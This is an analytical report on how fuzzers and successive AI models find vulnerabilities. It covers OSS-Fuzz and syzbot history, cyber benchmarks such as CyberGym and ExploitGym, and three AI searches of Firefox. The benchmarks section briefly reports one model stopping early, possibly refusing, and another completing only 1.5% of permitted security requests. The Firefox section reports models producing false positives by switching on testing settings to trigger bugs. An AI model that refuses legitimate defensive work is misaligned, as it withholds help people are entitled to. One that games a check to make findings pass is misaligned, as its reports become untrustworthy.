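Google's OSS-Fuzz is a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Five months after its launch in December 2016, it had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. Chang, Arya and colleagues counted 264 of these as potential vulnerabilities (*OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). By 2023 the service had found 36,000 bugs and 10,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects. *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects* puts the totals at 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025.

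Developers handled these reports fairly well. Kato and colleagues cite a study in which a typical OSS-Fuzz bug took about 2 days to fix once the service detected it. The median time from the bug's introduction to its fix was 324 days, so nearly all of the delay came before detection. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and also found that developers were often quick to patch, though reports sometimes arrived in large spikes.

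With Mythos Preview, the delay now comes after detection, and most of its severe candidates were still waiting for review in May 2026. Part of the reason is the form of the reports. A fuzzer supplies an input that crashes the program, so a developer can confirm the problem by running it. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) put OSS-Fuzz's false positive rate near zero and contrast it with AI scanners, which often raise false alarms. Even so, they acknowledge that finding more flaws adds to maintainers' work.

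### The kernel reports nobody fixed

Results have been less encouraging for the Linux kernel. Google's syzkaller, a fuzzer from 2015, generates sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. A service named syzbot has run syzkaller continuously since 2017 and emails its findings to kernel developers. By late 2023, it had detected about 17,000 problems and sent about 6,000 to the mailing lists, and its dashboard listed more than 4,800 as resolved (Nogikh, *Syzbot*, 2023). The count of fixed bugs has since passed 7,000 (*Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, 2026).

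Better bug finding did not speed up repair. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how kernel bugs get fixed, covers 6,946 repaired syzbot bugs. Half took more than 35 days to fix, and 13% took more than a year. The yearly median has stayed at around three weeks since 2019. On average, about half of the repair time passed before anyone posted a first patch. These figures somewhat understate how long repair takes, because they leave out every bug that nobody has fixed.

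*Open syzbot reports by kernel subsystem*, a kernel developer's 2019 list, covers about 500 reports, and the snapshot in *SoK* contains 364 open reports. These modest numbers are weak evidence that developers fixed the other bugs, because syzbot also closes reports without a fix. One reason it does so is that a bug has not reproduced for a long time, according to Taras Madan of Google, quoted by Stern (2026) in *Problem unfixing a bug report*.

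Developers fixed 52% of the bugs that syzbot reported within a week of their introduction, but only 24% of those that had been in the kernel for more than a year (Nogikh, 2025, *syzbot ci*). Presumably the author of a recent change still remembers it and feels responsible for it. This is a bad sign for fixing the flaws that AI models are now finding in old code, whose authors may have left years ago.

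Some developers ignore these reports on purpose. Theodore Tso (2026), who maintains file-system code, wrote on the kernel mailing list that the vast majority of the syzbot bugs he sees require administrator rights or a maliciously corrupted disk image. Neither he nor the people who set his budget consider these realistic attacks, and he won't spend his own time on them. Tetsuo Handa (2026) replied that a minor bug can stop syzbot from finding a serious one elsewhere, and that maintainers tend to stop responding, even to finished fixes, once syzbot is involved.

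*SyzRetrospector*, by Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, offers evidence for Handa's first point. It traced 20 kernel bugs by hand and found 2 that syzbot could not reach until developers had fixed a different bug that crashed the kernel first. On the severity of the neglected reports, *SyzScope* (2021) reported six bugs that were still open and that it had rated high-risk. It saw patches for two and received no word about the other four.

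Fixes also failed to reach older kernels that many devices still run. In October 2023, syzbot listed 421 open bugs for the long-term version 5.15, and 96 of them no longer occurred in the current kernel. Nogikh's slides attribute those 96 mainly to fixes that nobody had carried over to 5.15. Syzbot posts its reports on a public dashboard, often with a program that triggers the bug, so attackers can read about unfixed bugs too.

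### Does searching use up the supply?

Rescorla doubted the value of defensive searching partly because it lacked visible results. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, he looked for the improvement that years of finding and patching should have produced, but could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate for long periods. This does not establish that the rate is constant, because he could not use his data to distinguish a large supply of flaws from a slowly shrinking one.

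In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) asked whether software gets worse or better with age. They studied fifteen versions of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years and worked out when each vulnerability had entered the code. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% were already there at the start. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports from this original code was falling. The code that developers added or changed in each version had up to 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, and Ozment and Schechter expected those densities to rise as people found more.

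In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became more secure, but the researchers concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. So repairs make old code more secure, but new code keeps introducing flaws.

OSS-Fuzz usually finds a burst of bugs when a project joins, then keeps finding new ones at a constant rate, according to research by Zhu and Böhme cited in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025). About 77% of the new bugs come from recent code changes. Fuzzing therefore seems to remove many of the bugs it can reach in old code, while developers keep introducing more.

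Fixes can seem to outpace new bugs simply because many of the new bugs haven't been found yet. In 2022 the Linux news site LWN plotted bugs fixed against bugs introduced in each kernel release, and release 5.0, from 2019, appeared to be the point where fixes began to outnumber new bugs. When LWN repeated the analysis in 2025, release 5.0 had introduced more bugs than it fixed, because people had found more of its bugs since 2022.

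### What the next flaw costs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discovery depends on effort. They ran AFL and a second coverage-guided fuzzer, LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They then calculated what the same fuzzers would have done with more machines, on the generous assumption that twice the machines generate exactly twice as many inputs and share every useful one immediately. They found two regularities:

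- The time a fuzzer needs to find the same flaws is inversely proportional to the number of machines. Twice the machines find them in half the time.
- Within a fixed time, exponentially more machines find only linearly more new flaws, or fewer. If one additional flaw takes twice the machines, then two take four times as many and three take eight times as many.

Let T be the time one machine needs to find a certain set of flaws, and c the number of additional flaws that each doubling brings. With M machines:

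time to find the same flaws = T / M

additional flaws found in time T ≈ c × log₂ M

In a hypothetical example, one machine finds 20 flaws in 24 hours and each doubling adds one more:

| Machines | Time to find the same 20 flaws | Flaws found in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 20 |
| 2 | 12 hours | 21 |
| 4 | 6 hours | 22 |
| 16 | 1.5 hours | 24 |
| 1,024 | 1.4 minutes | 30 |

A thousandfold increase in machines makes the known flaws almost free to find but brings only ten new ones.

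The explanation is that some flaws are far easier to trigger than others. Böhme and Falk give the expected number of flaws that a simple random fuzzer finds with n inputs as:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here pᵢ is the chance that a single input triggers flaw i, and the sum runs over all the flaws. Suppose one input in a million triggers the easiest remaining flaw, one in two million the next and one in four million the one after that. Each flaw then takes about twice as many inputs to find as the one before. The experiments fit this uneven pattern. If every flaw were equally easy to trigger, the number of inputs needed would not grow exponentially.

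This gives a large advantage to whoever searches first and fixes what they find. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines and switches to 2.5 million for a month. It finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more.

Defenders keep this advantage only if they fix the bugs they find. If Google had left its five bugs open, an attacker could have found them with the same number of machines, 2.5 million, or in half a month with twice as many. For the kernel, an attacker doesn't need to repeat the search, because syzbot's public dashboard lists the bugs it has found.

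### How often two parties find the same flaw

Rescorla's argument also depends on attackers rarely finding the same flaws as defenders. In June 2004, a mailing list participant objected that people do tend to find the same flaws, and Rescorla agreed that the question was open and needed more study.

Two 2017 studies estimated how often different people find the same vulnerability, and their results differ by a factor of about three. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 public vulnerability records for software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. They estimated that 15 to 20% of vulnerabilities are found independently at least twice within a year.

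The gap arises mostly because the teams counted different things. The owners of a private stockpile want flaws that will last, so their collection probably favors ones that are hard to find. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it missed cases where the second finder kept the flaw secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports on heavily searched products, where many researchers use similar tools and compete for the same rewards. Neither team could see which flaws attackers in general held.

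If an attacker held 100 zero-days and the yearly rate stayed constant, about 75 would still be secret after five years at RAND's rate, but only 33 to 44 at the higher rate. At the higher rate, each defensive fix is therefore more likely to remove a vulnerability that an attacker holds.

AI models have probably made both estimates too low. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, says duplicate bug reports from different people now arrive every day, which had never happened before (quoted in Willison 2026). He says total reports have grown from two or three a week to five or ten a day within about two years, and most of the recent ones are correct.

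### Did fuzzing favour defenders?

The evidence suggests that defenders have the advantage with flaws that crash a program, in projects that have someone to fix them. They found and repaired tens of thousands of these bugs, usually within days of detection. Continuous fuzzing now catches many mistakes soon after developers make them. The effort needed to find further bugs grows exponentially, so an attacker with the same fuzzer needs many times more effort than a diligent defender to find what is left.

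Exploit prices offer some indirect evidence that fuzzing made exploits harder to develop. Pesoli and colleagues cite press reports that a broker offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, and that people in the trade attributed rising prices to the extra time and complexity involved. But Apple, Google and others also added sandboxes and other protections in those years, so fuzzing can't account for the whole increase. Attackers also kept buying exploits. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that automated testing changed the attackers' zero-day advantage but did not eliminate it.

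The claim is much weaker for flaws that don't cause a crash, and for other projects. OSS-Fuzz covered 1,320 projects in August 2025, a small part of the software in use. Kernel developers received free, high-quality reports from Google for nine years and still left many unanswered. Nobody knows how many break-ins there would have been without fuzzing. Fuzzers did become a routine part of defence, as Carlini and colleagues say, but they mainly helped defenders who could act on the results.

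### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

Böhme and Falk's results hold for a fixed fuzzer. Adding machines increases n, the number of inputs, but doesn't change any pᵢ. Several practitioners made this point in comments on the paper. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, noted that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the effort needed to find a particular bug by orders of magnitude.

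A new AI model can change pᵢ, the chance that one attempt finds flaw i. Code in which one method has stopped finding flaws can therefore still contain many that another method can find. A crash-seeking fuzzer, for example, has a pᵢ of zero for the clinic website's missing permission check, so running it on more machines won't help. If a model that reads the code has a 1 in 50 chance of noticing the flaw on each attempt, 50 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of finding it.

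Bursey and colleagues studied 695 bugs that syzbot found by running the syzkaller fuzzer on the Linux kernel. They found that 40% had been out of the fuzzer's reach for more than 258 days, until someone changed the kernel or the tool. One flaw entered the kernel's code for the nilfs file system in August 2014, but syzkaller had no description of how to exercise that code until September 2020. Syzbot found the flaw 57 days later. An attacker who knew the file system could have found it at any time in those six years.

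Language models are a much larger change of method. Tan (2026), in *\[RFC\] VEGA*, reports that an AI code-auditing tool has found hundreds of valid bugs in the Linux kernel since February 2026, after syzbot had fuzzed it for almost nine years. Mythos Preview found long-lived flaws in OpenBSD, whose original code had seemed to be running out of them in 2006. Ozment and Schechter measured a real fall, but only in the flaws that people could find with the methods of the time. The models have not made fuzzers redundant. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, estimates that the two methods' discoveries in Chrome's JavaScript engine overlap by between 25% and roughly 60%, depending on the measure.

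The fuzzing record therefore supports two different forecasts. If a new model mostly does the same work as its predecessor faster and at lower cost, the computation needed to find more bugs should grow exponentially, and a well-maintained program should yield fewer each time. If the new model correctly analyzes code that its predecessor got wrong, it may find another burst of bugs like the one that follows a project's entry into OSS-Fuzz, and maintainers will have to handle such a burst each time a model improves in this way.

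## What benchmarks measure from one model generation to the next

Real searches for vulnerabilities don't clearly show how much a new model improves on its predecessor, because the code, the effort and the number of reviewers change from one search to the next. A benchmark keeps more of these factors constant by giving every model the same tasks and scoring the results by the same rule.

### Four kinds of task

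Testers can ask a model to do any of four things:

- Reproduce a known flaw. The model gets the code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it.
- Find an unknown flaw. The model gets the code without any hint.
- Build an exploit. The model gets a flaw and has to turn it into unauthorised control of the program or machine.
- Complete a simulated intrusion. The model has to break into a network of deliberately vulnerable machines and work its way to a target.

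Searching without a hint is the task closest to a new model finding flaws in code that an older one has already searched. It is also the hardest to score, since nobody has a complete list of a program's flaws. Most benchmarks therefore use flaws that someone has already found and fixed. Reproducing a known flaw requires part of the same skill, because anyone searching for new flaws also has to prove that a suspected flaw is real. It also resembles an attacker's work on an n-day.

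Exploit-building tests show how dangerous a flaw is and how soon attackers could use a published fix. Simulated intrusions test what a model can do with flaws it already knows about, and give little evidence about how many are left.

### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 open-source projects. The model gets the unfixed code, typically almost 400,000 lines, and a description of the flaw in about two dozen words. It succeeds if it writes an input that crashes the unfixed version, with sanitizers on, but not the fixed one.

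In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws, and GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of a sample of 300. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 81.8%, Claude Mythos 5 had scored 83.8% and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, had scored 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

CyberGym contains only faults that a sanitizer can detect, mainly memory errors in C and C++ code, so its scores don't cover flaws like the clinic website's missing permission check. The scores also depend on the description given to the model. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with it and 3.5% without it.

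CyberGym also compares two model generations by having GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the current versions of 431 projects that OSS-Fuzz already tested. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 found by both. GPT-5 therefore found 18 flaws that GPT-4.1 missed, but missed 3 that GPT-4.1 found. Some of this difference may be chance, since two runs of the same model can also find different flaws.

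*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 920 flaws that a model has to find, reproduce and repair. The models were good at writing patches but much less reliable at finding and reproducing the flaws. Maintainers have more trouble fixing flaws than finding and reproducing them, partly because someone still has to review and release a patch that passes a benchmark's tests.

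### ExploitGym and the effect of the harness

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit. It uses 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome and several other browsers) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Most of the flaws in ordinary programs came from OSS-Fuzz, and the kernel flaws came from syzbot and a Google exploit competition. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to read a secret that it could reach only by taking unauthorised control. A second AI model then checks that the first used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

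The academic results below are for programs with their standard defences switched off, and switching them on substantially reduced the number of successes. The later scores come from OpenAI, as reported by Neowin for June, Penligent for September and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) for November.

| Published | Tester | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
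| May 2026 | Academic team | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% |
| May 2026 | Academic team | GPT-5.4 | 6.0% |
| May 2026 | Academic team | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
| May 2026 | Academic team | Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 26.0% |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% |
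| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

Scores in the table are comparable only when the same tester ran both models in the same way. GPT-5.5 appears twice, and its June score is almost double its May score. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym than GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model it replaced, although the table seems to show the reverse. OpenAI ran that comparison on a new internal version of the test. In the two most recent pairs, the same tester probably ran both models in the same way, and the scores rose by 12 and 16 percentage points.

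A model's score can change with the test set-up. More reasoning raised GPT-5's score on a sample of CyberGym tasks from 7.7% to 22.0%. The harness can also affect which tasks a model solves without changing its total score much. Four harnesses running GPT-4.1 on CyberGym had similar success rates, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone.

Time limits favour faster models. Lee and Brumley (2026) point out in *ExploitBench* that ExploitGym's two-hour limit allowed some models about eight times as many steps as others. Their benchmark instead sets a limit of 300 turns. When OpenAI doubled that limit, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed.

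A model can also fail because it stops early. In the academic ExploitGym tests, Claude Opus 4.7 built 7 exploits, while the older Opus 4.6 built 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, so it may have refused or given up. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

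A single score is a poor guide to what a determined user could get from a model. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced single scores with a curve of performance at different levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because longer runs, more training or a different harness could bring out more capability. Both attackers and defenders could get better results from an existing model by improving the harness.

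### ExploitBench and flaws newer than the training data

ExploitBench consists of 41 flaws in the browser engine V8, all reported since 2024. Lee and Brumley give the model a description of each flaw and its fix, so the task resembles attacking a browser that hasn't been updated. They divide exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants, and a program checks each step. V8's usual defences stay on.

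In the May 2026 results, the eight publicly available models often triggered crashes, and several also gained limited control of memory on some flaws. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past the engine's internal sandbox, which confines such control to part of the program's memory. It did so on one flaw, where it reached the top step only in OpenAI's own harness. Mythos Preview reached the top step on 18 of the 41 flaws in a plain harness. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra 100% on OpenAI's version of the test, according to Penligent, so within four months ExploitBench could no longer measure further progress.

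All 41 flaws and their fixes were public, and some had been discussed publicly, so the models might have learned about them in training. To check this, OpenAI tested them on 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%. Since 39.0% of 20 is not a whole number, the scores are presumably averages over several attempts.

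Both models did far worse on the new flaws than on the old ones. They may have benefited from training on the old flaws, or the new flaws may be harder to exploit. The results on the 20 flaws don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that Astra's lead over Sol doesn't depend on remembered answers, because Astra succeeded more than three times as often as Sol on flaws it could not have seen in training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

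CyberGym made a similar check in 2025, comparing each model's scores on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. It found no statistically significant difference for any of four models, but with only 142 newer flaws, the test could easily have missed a real drop. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 9.7% on the older flaws and 5.6% on the newer ones. The newest flaw in CyberGym also dates from April 2025, so models from 2026 may have trained on material about every flaw in it.

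### Searches without an answer key

Testers can avoid leaked answers by testing a model on current software. The security company Irregular does this in FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. The model gets a goal that testers can verify, such as changing data it should not be able to change, but nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a solution in advance. Some challenges require a zero-day, while others can be solved with a known flaw.

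Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which the company wrote after working with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table shows the share of challenges each model solved at each level of difficulty Irregular predicted.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

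Both models did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the predictions were a rough guide at best. Still, the results are stronger evidence than those from CyberGym or ExploitGym that a new model finds vulnerabilities its predecessor could not. Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed in the same targets, including one in a widely used database.

OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that a suitably equipped model can find zero-days in many well-defended systems and devise novel attacks on them without human direction. Irregular's results support a narrower conclusion. One of the exploits Irregular describes worked in a browser engine with the browser's content sandbox turned off, and it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

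OpenAI's largest published result for GPT-6 Cyber also comes from an open search. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that looks for Linux kernel flaws, confirms them, tries to exploit them and drafts patches. According to Bot Mutiny, the model reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 in the same harness. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 for each flaw exploited and patched.

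These totals include flaws that other people had found. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. The comparison with Sol counts exploits, so it combines any improvement in finding flaws with the improvement in exploiting them. Nobody knows how many flaws the kernel contains, so the totals can't show what share the model found.

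### Full marks and false reports

A benchmark is saturated when models solve nearly all its tasks, which leaves little room for scores to reflect further gains. For example, on the vulnerability research and exploitation tasks in Irregular's older suite of 22 short challenges, average success rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra. The improvement between the same two models was much larger on FrontierCyber.

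CyberGym is close to the same point. It checked 300 of its descriptions by hand and judged 96% good enough, so perhaps 4% of the tasks are unclear and the highest fair score may be a little below 100%. Scores on ExploitGym have more room to rise, but the highest possible score is unknown because some of its flaws may not be exploitable. This might explain why Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and only 42.4% on ExploitGym, although OpenAI had described ExploitBench as the harder task.

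When scores are close to the maximum, it helps to compare failure rates instead of success rates. Mythos 5.2 scored only about 11 points higher than its predecessor on CVE Rediscovery, but the share of flaws it missed fell by half, from 21.7% to 10.4%.

CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench all let a model try repeatedly, and none of them subtracts points for failed attempts. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but a maintainer also has to deal with false reports. Suppose two models each find 80 of the 100 flaws in a program, but one also sends 10 false reports and the other sends 400. They would get the same score, but at an hour per report, the maintainer would spend 390 more hours on the second model's reports.

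Evidence on false reports comes mostly from searches of real software, such as the outside review that confirmed about nine in ten of Mythos Preview's severe findings. Anthropic says that Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs with the model and considered its false positive rate better than human testers'. These results depend on the harness and the people running it as well as the model, so another user of the same model may get a worse rate.

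OpenAI has an internal test that comes closer to measuring what a maintainer needs. A model searches a project that contains a known flaw and earns points for severe, actionable findings, a working demonstration and a good report. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse on this test than the general-purpose Sol, although it was better at building exploits on ExploitGym. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports.

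### Cyber ranges and the open-weight lag

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole intrusion in its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build with vulnerabilities inside. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs, and its score is the average number of steps it completes. A run ends after 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

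Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. Among later models, average success on CyScenarioBench, a similar test from Irregular, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one does not show that a model could get through a well-defended network.

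AISI uses the ranges, along with 70 shorter tasks, to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The short tasks cover skills such as finding vulnerabilities and figuring out how a program works when its source code is unavailable. Their difficulty runs from what a technically trained beginner could solve to what takes more than ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. AISI then looks for the earlier closed model with the most similar results and measures the lag as the time between the two release dates.

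| Open-weight model | Lag on the short tasks | Lag on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months, matching Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Just under 7 months, matching Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months, matching Claude Opus 4.5 | More than 7 months, below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months is how far GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open-weight models, lags behind closed models. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months. It treats the short tasks as better evidence than the cyber ranges, because it has few ranges and a model may stall in one because it lacks persistence, not security skill. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. When it repeated the comparison with all 96 of its short tasks and twenty times as many tokens, each open-weight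 model still matched the same closed models as before.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. A user could make about 45 attempts with the open-weight model for the price of one with the closed model. When a search needs many attempts, this partly makes up for the open-weight model's lower ability.

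Open-weight models' lag behind closed models is measured in time, so it can stay the same while the gap in ability grows. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest improvements AISI had seen. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump, so the results are an uncertain basis for deciding how long to restrict a model.

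## What newer models find in code already searched

Firefox offers the best evidence on whether a program runs out of flaws as better models search it. Between February and November 2026, three models from two companies searched the browser in turn, finding 22, 271 and 81 vulnerabilities respectively. Mozilla had fixed most of each model's findings before it received the next model's.

### Three searches of Firefox

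Anthropic ran its first search of Firefox over two weeks in early 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, the search found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity, and Mozilla shipped the fixes in Firefox 148 on 24 February.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how its engineers then built their own harness on top of their fuzzing system. The harness starts many temporary virtual machines and gives each one a source file to search. It tells the model that the file contains a bug and prompts it to write a test that triggers the bug. For memory errors, a sanitizer checks whether the test worked, and if it didn't, the model keeps trying. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Brian Grinstead of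 Mozilla counts fewer than 15 false positives. In most of them, the model had changed a condition that an attacker could not change, for example by switching on a setting meant for testing.

The engineers first ran Opus 4.6 in this harness and later switched to Mythos Preview, which found the 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150. One flaw had been in the browser for 20 years. A very small test could trigger another flaw, in table layout, that fuzzers had missed for years.

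OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber came next, and OpenAI says it found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated them high in severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the model also showed that 30 issues Mozilla already knew about were more severe than earlier reports had suggested.

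| Model | Who ran the search | Vulnerabilities | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mozilla | 271 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | 81 | 81 |

All 81 of the GPT-6 Cyber flaws are high in severity, so the fair comparison is with Mythos Preview's 180 high-severity flaws, not all 271. On that basis, the number of flaws found fell by 55% rather than 70%. High-severity flaws made up about two thirds of the total for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview's much larger total did not come from a larger share of minor flaws.

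No model before GPT-6 Cyber had found all the serious flaws in Firefox. Mythos Preview found 180 after Opus 4.6 had searched the code. GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 more, even though Mozilla had kept searching with frontier models in the months between.

The fall from 180 to 81 may not mean that the supply is running down, because nobody knows how much GPT-6 Cyber's search differed in thoroughness from Mythos Preview's. If the two searches had been equally thorough and nobody had changed the code, the counts would fit a starting supply of about 327 high-severity flaws, with each search finding 55% of those present and 66 remaining after both. But thoroughness clearly differed between the earlier searches by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If those had been equally thorough, the second should have found fewer flaws than the first, and it found 13 times as many.

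### Monthly totals and later releases

Mozilla's monthly totals include flaws from every source, so they give some idea of what happened apart from these three searches. Firefox typically received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, then 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla gives a breakdown for April, with three of the categories only as rough thirds of 111:

| Source of the flaws fixed in April 2026 | Fixes |
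|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same harness | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Without the harness, Mozilla would still have made about 78 fixes in April, roughly three times its usual monthly number in 2025. It had noticed a large increase in reports from people outside the company, some of whom were probably also using AI models.

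The autumn counts each cover a single release. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, gives 76 vulnerabilities for the release at the end of September. Firefox 159, released a month later, had 167 security fixes. The headline of TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's AI with all of them, but the article credits it with dozens. If Firefox 159 included fixes for all 81 flaws OpenAI found, the other 86 fixes would be close to September's 76. That would fit a pattern of new models adding bursts of findings to a fairly steady flow.

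Even the lower figure is well above a typical month in 2025. It is far below the number for Firefox 150, but Mozilla made two changes in the meantime. One was a faster release cycle, which Firefox has followed since September, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. If releases come twice as often and engineers keep fixing flaws at the same rate, each release contains half as many fixes.

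Mozilla has also changed how it reports flaws found by its own staff. It used to group them, so three CVEs in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each memory error found internally, so the same 316 bugs could produce about a hundred times as many entries today, with no change in how safe the browser is. Braun and Kerschbaumer caution that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because software makers don't have to request CVEs for flaws they find themselves.

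### Why the three counts are hard to compare

After Anthropic had searched Firefox with Opus 4.6, Mozilla's engineers found many more unknown vulnerabilities with the same model by running it in their own harness and asking it to look for sandbox escapes. Some of the increase from 22 to 271 would therefore probably have happened without a new model. Mozilla credits both much more capable models and its own dramatically improved techniques for steering them.

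A reader made this objection in the comments on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), pointing out that Mozilla had not run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same code under the same conditions. Another reader replied that Mozilla's developers were trying to improve their browser, not to write an academic paper. Both points are fair. In the April breakdown, Mythos Preview accounts for about eight times as many fixes as the other models in the same harness, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the models may have had very different amounts of time and searched different files.

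Computing power raises a similar problem, because more of it lets a campaign search files that no model has yet examined, and those may contain flaws that are easy to find. Mozilla's harness searched file by file, with targets chosen using human judgement and automatic signals. A campaign that covered ten times as many files could find far more flaws even with the same model.

Firefox's developers also kept changing the code, so some of the 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found may have been introduced after April, too late for Mythos Preview to find in its first search. Finding recently introduced flaws is useful to Mozilla, but it doesn't show that an older model missed anything.

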